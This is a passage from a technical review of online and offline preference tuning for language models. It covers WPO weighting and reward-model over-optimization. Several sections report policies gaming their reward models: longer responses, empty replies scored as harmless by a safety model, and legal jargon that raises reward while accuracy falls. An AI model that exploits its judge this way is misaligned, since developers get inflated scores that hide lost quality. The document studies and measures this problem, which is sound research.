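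For long responses the product is tiny and varies enormously, so WPO uses an average per token and adjusts for how predictable the text is. The weight for each response is

$$w(x,y) = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{p_t(y_t)}{\sum_{v} p_t(v)^2}\right)^{1/T}$$

where T is the number of tokens in the response and pₜ(v) is the policy's probability for token v at position t. The pair's weight is the product of its two responses' weights. The denominator is the average probability of a token that the policy samples itself. If three possible tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, it is 0.54, so the most common token contributes a ratio of 1.30 and the rarest 0.19. Swapping the labels in a pair leaves WPO's weight unchanged, whereas it reverses the sign of preference perplexity.

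*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that WPO doesn't correctly adjust for old data, though it consistently improved on DPO in that paper's experiments. One problem is that WPO never divides by μ. If the old model wrote one pair ten times as often as another, but the current policy would write both equally often, a correct weight would be ten times as large for the rarer pair. WPO weights them equally, so the more common pair still has ten times the influence.

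On stored pairs from UltraFeedback, WPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 20.6% to 24.4% for a Mistral model and from 28.2% to 33.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, averaged over five runs. Without the adjustment for predictability, the Mistral model reached 22.0%. When the data also included responses from the starting model, WPO raised the win rate by 4.1 points for Mistral and 1.6 for Llama. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that reweighting doesn't close the gap with fresh responses.

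They also tried weighting each pair by only one of its responses. Using the rejected response alone worked about as well as full WPO, while using the chosen response alone did worse than plain DPO in most settings. Preference perplexity also rises with the probability of the rejected response, so WPO and DOTA both favor pairs whose rejected response the policy is likely to write. But WPO gives more weight to pairs whose chosen response is also likely, while DOTA favors those whose chosen response is unlikely.

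## Whether higher scores mean better alignment

Most evidence for online tuning consists of higher scores from a reward model or an AI judge. A policy can earn such scores by writing better responses or by exploiting the judge's errors. Online tuning makes exploitation easier because the reward model scores responses unlike those it was trained on. The score can exaggerate the policy's improvement even before over-optimization lowers true quality.

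### How a useful score becomes misleading

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible responses to one prompt. Their true qualities are 0.9 for y₁, 0.6 for y₂ and 0.4 for y₃. The reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, overrating y₃ because of a superficial feature. The table shows the effect of weakening the KL penalty, calculated with the formula for the best policy from the first section. The last column shows how often the reward model correctly ranks two different responses sampled from the policy.

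| β | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | Average score | Average quality | KL divergence | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0 | 92% |
| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 | 0.20 | 80% |
| 0.03 | 92% | 1% | 7% | 0.620 | 0.861 | 0.64 | 10% |
| 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 | 0.91 | 0% |
| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 | 2.30 | 0% |

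At first the policy shifts probability from y₂ to y₁, a pair the reward model ranks correctly. Once y₂ has almost no probability left, the score can rise further only if the policy shifts probability from y₁ to y₃. The score increases in every row, but quality peaks at β = 0.03 and ends up lower than before training.

When quality is highest, the reward model's accuracy has already dropped to 10%, because the policy no longer produces the response that the reward model could identify as worse. Accuracy can therefore fall before training begins to do harm, so a drop is a warning sign but not proof of harm.

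Quality doesn't always follow this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model's errors do damage only if they favor particular kinds of response. If the model overrates every response equally, the ranking stays the same.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) describes two common explanations for errors in a reward model's scores. The model may give high scores to poor responses of a kind absent from its training data, or it may have learned a misleading pattern from that data, such as a preference for longer responses. New comparisons can correct the first problem, but they correct the second only if the people or models making them don't have the same bias.

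### Accuracy during an online run

The online method's win rate eventually fell. Tang and colleagues suggest this was partly because their preference model became less accurate as the policy moved away from the original data. The lower accuracy may also be partly due to harder comparisons, as in the example above.

Larger policies reached higher peaks but still over-optimized, at about the same KL divergence. Tang and colleagues conclude that the preference model was the bottleneck.

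Over-optimization can't explain the online method's lead in these experiments. The final win rates came from the larger model used in place of human judges, so a policy that exploited the smaller preference model's errors would have lost comparisons.

### Longer responses and weaker mathematics

The reward model that Lanchantin and colleagues used for open-ended tasks gave higher scores to long responses, and the online and semi-online policies learned to write them. The researchers left the training loss unchanged but corrected for length when choosing and evaluating models. They kept the checkpoint of each model with the highest length-normalized reward on about 470 held-out prompts, and they reported length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval. The judges were versions of GPT-4, not the training reward model. Length alone is therefore unlikely to explain these policies' large lead over offline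 DPO, though the researchers acknowledge that some exploitation of the reward model may remain.

The mathematics runs that collapsed to very short responses had the opposite problem. Early in training, short responses were more likely to be correct, and even reliable answer-checking software doesn't prevent this kind of shortcut.

Better scores for conversation also came with a loss of mathematical ability. The table shows results of online DPO on different prompts. GPT-4o judged the responses for the last two columns.

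| Model | Training prompts | Math500 | AMC23 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 47.4 | 23.7 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Open-ended | 35.0 | 15.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics | 58.7 | 32.9 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Both | 57.3 | 31.7 | 65.6 | 57.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | None | 67.2 | 46.6 | 43.5 | 56.4 |

After training on open-ended prompts, the 8B model scored 19 points higher on AlpacaEval than the 70B model but solved about half as many Math500 problems. Adding mathematics problems to the training prompts prevented the loss and slightly improved the conversational scores. The experiment doesn't show that online tuning caused the loss, because it includes no mathematics scores for a model tuned offline on the same open-ended prompts.

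### High win rates with a weak judge

Oh and colleagues compared each policy's win rate with its average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. They report that when DeBERTa, a weak reward model, judged harmlessness, win rates were often above 90% while accuracy fell by more than 10 points. One Llama model replied to a question about naphthalene with a remark about an election.

The table shows some of the averages for randomly chosen pairs, with win rates from the training judge and standard deviations over three runs.

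| Task | Judge | Policy | Win rate | Change in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | DeBERTa | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% ± 1.3 | −5.3 ± 1.5 |
| Harmlessness | DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 73.7% ± 38.7 | −11.5 ± 16.0 |
| Helpfulness | DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 96.1% ± 1.3 | +2.2 ± 0.9 |
| Instructions | Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | 45.9% ± 25.8 | −10.4 ± 17.9 |
| Instructions | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% ± 0.1 | +0.1 ± 0.1 |

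The Qwen result on harmlessness is the clearest sign that training exploited the judge, because the win rate was nearly perfect and the loss of accuracy varied little between runs. The Llama average on the same task is harder to interpret. The mean and standard deviation of the three win rates imply that one was about 29%, so at least one run failed even by the training judge's standard. With Skywork, a much stronger reward model, the average win rate was below 50%, which looks more like unstable training than exploitation of the judge.

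Using DeBERTa as the judge did no such damage on helpfulness, so a weak judge doesn't always lead to lost ability. The GPT-5 run was stable, but the better judge may not be the only reason, because that run also used a larger policy and a learning rate one-fifth as high.

Another run shows a policy exploiting a judge that measures quality too narrowly. Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B with Beaver, a reward model for safety, and checked the trained model's responses to 16 prompts. After 200 updates, 10 responses were empty, and by 500 all 16 were. Meanwhile, the win rate rose from 50% to over 70%. Beaver may have scored empty responses higher because they can't be harmful.

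Oh and colleagues did not run an offline version of these experiments, so their results don't show whether stored pairs labelled by the same judges would have done less damage.

### Online and offline DPO with the same reward model

*CroCo* compares online and offline tuning. Its offline model gained about 0.6 points on Danish tasks, while its online model stayed within 0.2 of the starting score. The paper attributes the difference to a feedback loop between the policy and the reward model, but it doesn't show the reward model's score rising while quality stayed flat, which would be the sign of such a loop. The comparison was also uneven, because the offline pairs were chosen from 64 responses per prompt and the online pairs from 16. The paper calls the result suggestive because it covers one language and one online method.

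It also cites Pan and colleagues' argument that online DPO amounts to supervised fine-tuning, but that argument doesn't apply here because the policy generated both responses in every pair.

### Offline tuning over-optimizes too

Training on a fixed dataset can still over-optimize a policy. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using offline DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of β. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As KL divergence increased, the win rate rose and then fell with all three losses. With a weak KL penalty, the 6.9B models often reached their highest win rate after training on only a quarter of the data.

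The largest model was less prone to over-optimization, especially with IPO. Correcting for length changed the tradeoff between win rate and KL divergence, but it didn't prevent the decline in win rate and may have made it worse. The models therefore over-optimized other patterns besides length.

Tang and colleagues found that online tuning does better than offline tuning at equal KL divergence, though both over-optimize. This comparison is useful, but a low KL divergence doesn't guarantee that a policy is still sound. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model trained with GRPO on a flawed reward. Between updates 15 and 45, its reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The KL divergence was still only about 0.007. By the end of training, the model cited more sources and used more legal jargon, but its accuracy on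 a larger test had dropped by 43 points.

### How much fresh labels help

Developers can also keep collecting judgements on new responses and retrain the reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, estimated the benefit from experiments in which a fixed reward model stood in for human judgement. They found that the true score after training to a KL divergence of d² follows

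$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where a and b are constants. The first term is the initial improvement, and the second eventually reverses it. If developers divide the same distance into k equal rounds and retrain the reward model before each one, the formula becomes

$$R_k(d) = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k)$$

At the distance where a single round would peak, two rounds would give 69% more improvement. But log k grows slowly, so adding the same amount again would take four rounds in total. The estimate assumes that a and b stay the same in every round, and the researchers expect it to fail when rounds become very short. Retraining also doesn't remove the errors reflected in a, including those from random noise in the scores.

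*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested retraining over four rounds. The policy had 410 million parameters, and a simulated judge with 7 billion parameters provided labels for 1,000 prompts in each round. Over-optimization decreased but didn't disappear, and for most methods the gains shrank after the third round. Training the reward model on the labels from all rounds worked best by far, partly because it had four times as many labels in the last round as in the first.

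Restarting the policy from the SFT model in each round was also reliable. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimization. This is a concern for online tuning, which normally trains one policy without restarts.

Most online tuning keeps the reward model fixed, so it gets none of this benefit. Even frequent retraining may not be enough. Asghari and colleagues updated their reward model after every 64 labels but still needed the affirmative nudge, the small positive constant added to each training signal, to prevent a late collapse. Using an earlier saved model or a lower learning rate avoided the worst of the collapse but gave weaker results.

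If one response has a 70% predicted chance of beating the other, adding a constant of 0.05 changes their signals from 0.2 and −0.2 to 0.25 and −0.15. Training then raises the probability of the better response more than it lowers that of the worse one.

Asghari and colleagues don't explain why this works. One possibility is that equal and opposite signals control only how likely the two responses are relative to each other, as in DPO, so probability can shift to text that the policy never samples. The addition would counter this by making sampled text more likely overall. Because it changes how the policy learns but not the reward model, its success suggests that outdated scores weren't the only cause of the collapse.

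### What selection does to the reward model's errors

Choosing pairs by reward gap could make over-optimization worse. Suppose one response in 100 has a feature that the reward model overrates by 5 points, and scores otherwise have a standard deviation of 1. About 2% of random pairs contain such a response. If each pair instead consists of the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 responses, the preferred response will be an overrated one in about 15% of pairs. OPTune's weighted loss would give those pairs extra weight because their gaps are large. Small random errors matter less because they rarely reverse the ranking of two responses with very different scores.

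Choosing pairs by uncertainty could expose the same error. If the heads in an ensemble disagree about the overrated feature, the rule selects a pair containing it for the judge to label, and that label can correct the reward model. This works only if the reward model is still being trained. It also won't work if every head has learned the same mistake, such as a preference for length, because the heads will then agree.

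Both effects are inferences, and none of these studies tests them directly. Asghari and colleagues found that choosing by variance improved the win rate but didn't measure whether it reduced exploitation. The closest evidence comes from Oh and colleagues, whose active rule prevented Gemma-2B's collapses on harmlessness. But that rule relies on the policy's own implicit rewards and the judges never changed, so it can't have worked by correcting a reward model. On general instructions with DeBERTa, Llama's accuracy rose by 1.1 points on average with random choice but fell by 9.4 points with the active rule.

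### Measuring real improvement

A judge not used in training can reveal exploitation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes measuring over-optimization by the gap between the training reward model's score and that of a held-out one. In the three-response example, a held-out model without the bias toward y₃ would give lower scores as y₃ became common. A held-out model with the same bias would not reveal the problem, so the two should be trained on different data and preferably built on different underlying models.

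Tang and colleagues and Asghari and colleagues use a large model as a simulated judge and treat its preferences as the truth. Their tests can therefore detect exploitation of the smaller reward model, but they can't show whether people would agree with the large one.

Some gains from online tuning also appear in more independent tests. Human raters in Guo and colleagues' study preferred the online models in all five comparisons, and online DPO improved Apertus's scores on instructions that software can check. Over-optimization is therefore unlikely to explain the whole advantage, though it could explain much of a gain measured only by the training judge.

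The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends held-out human judgements, adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks as well as the reward model's score. Developers also need to test abilities that the training prompts don't cover, as Lanchantin and colleagues did with mathematics, and to test several saved versions of a model, because quality may peak long before the score does.

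Human evaluation needs far fewer comparisons than training. With 400 independent comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 points, which is small enough to give reasonable evidence of a 5-point lead. Those 400 comparisons are 2% of the 20,000 labels in Asghari and colleagues' most efficient result.
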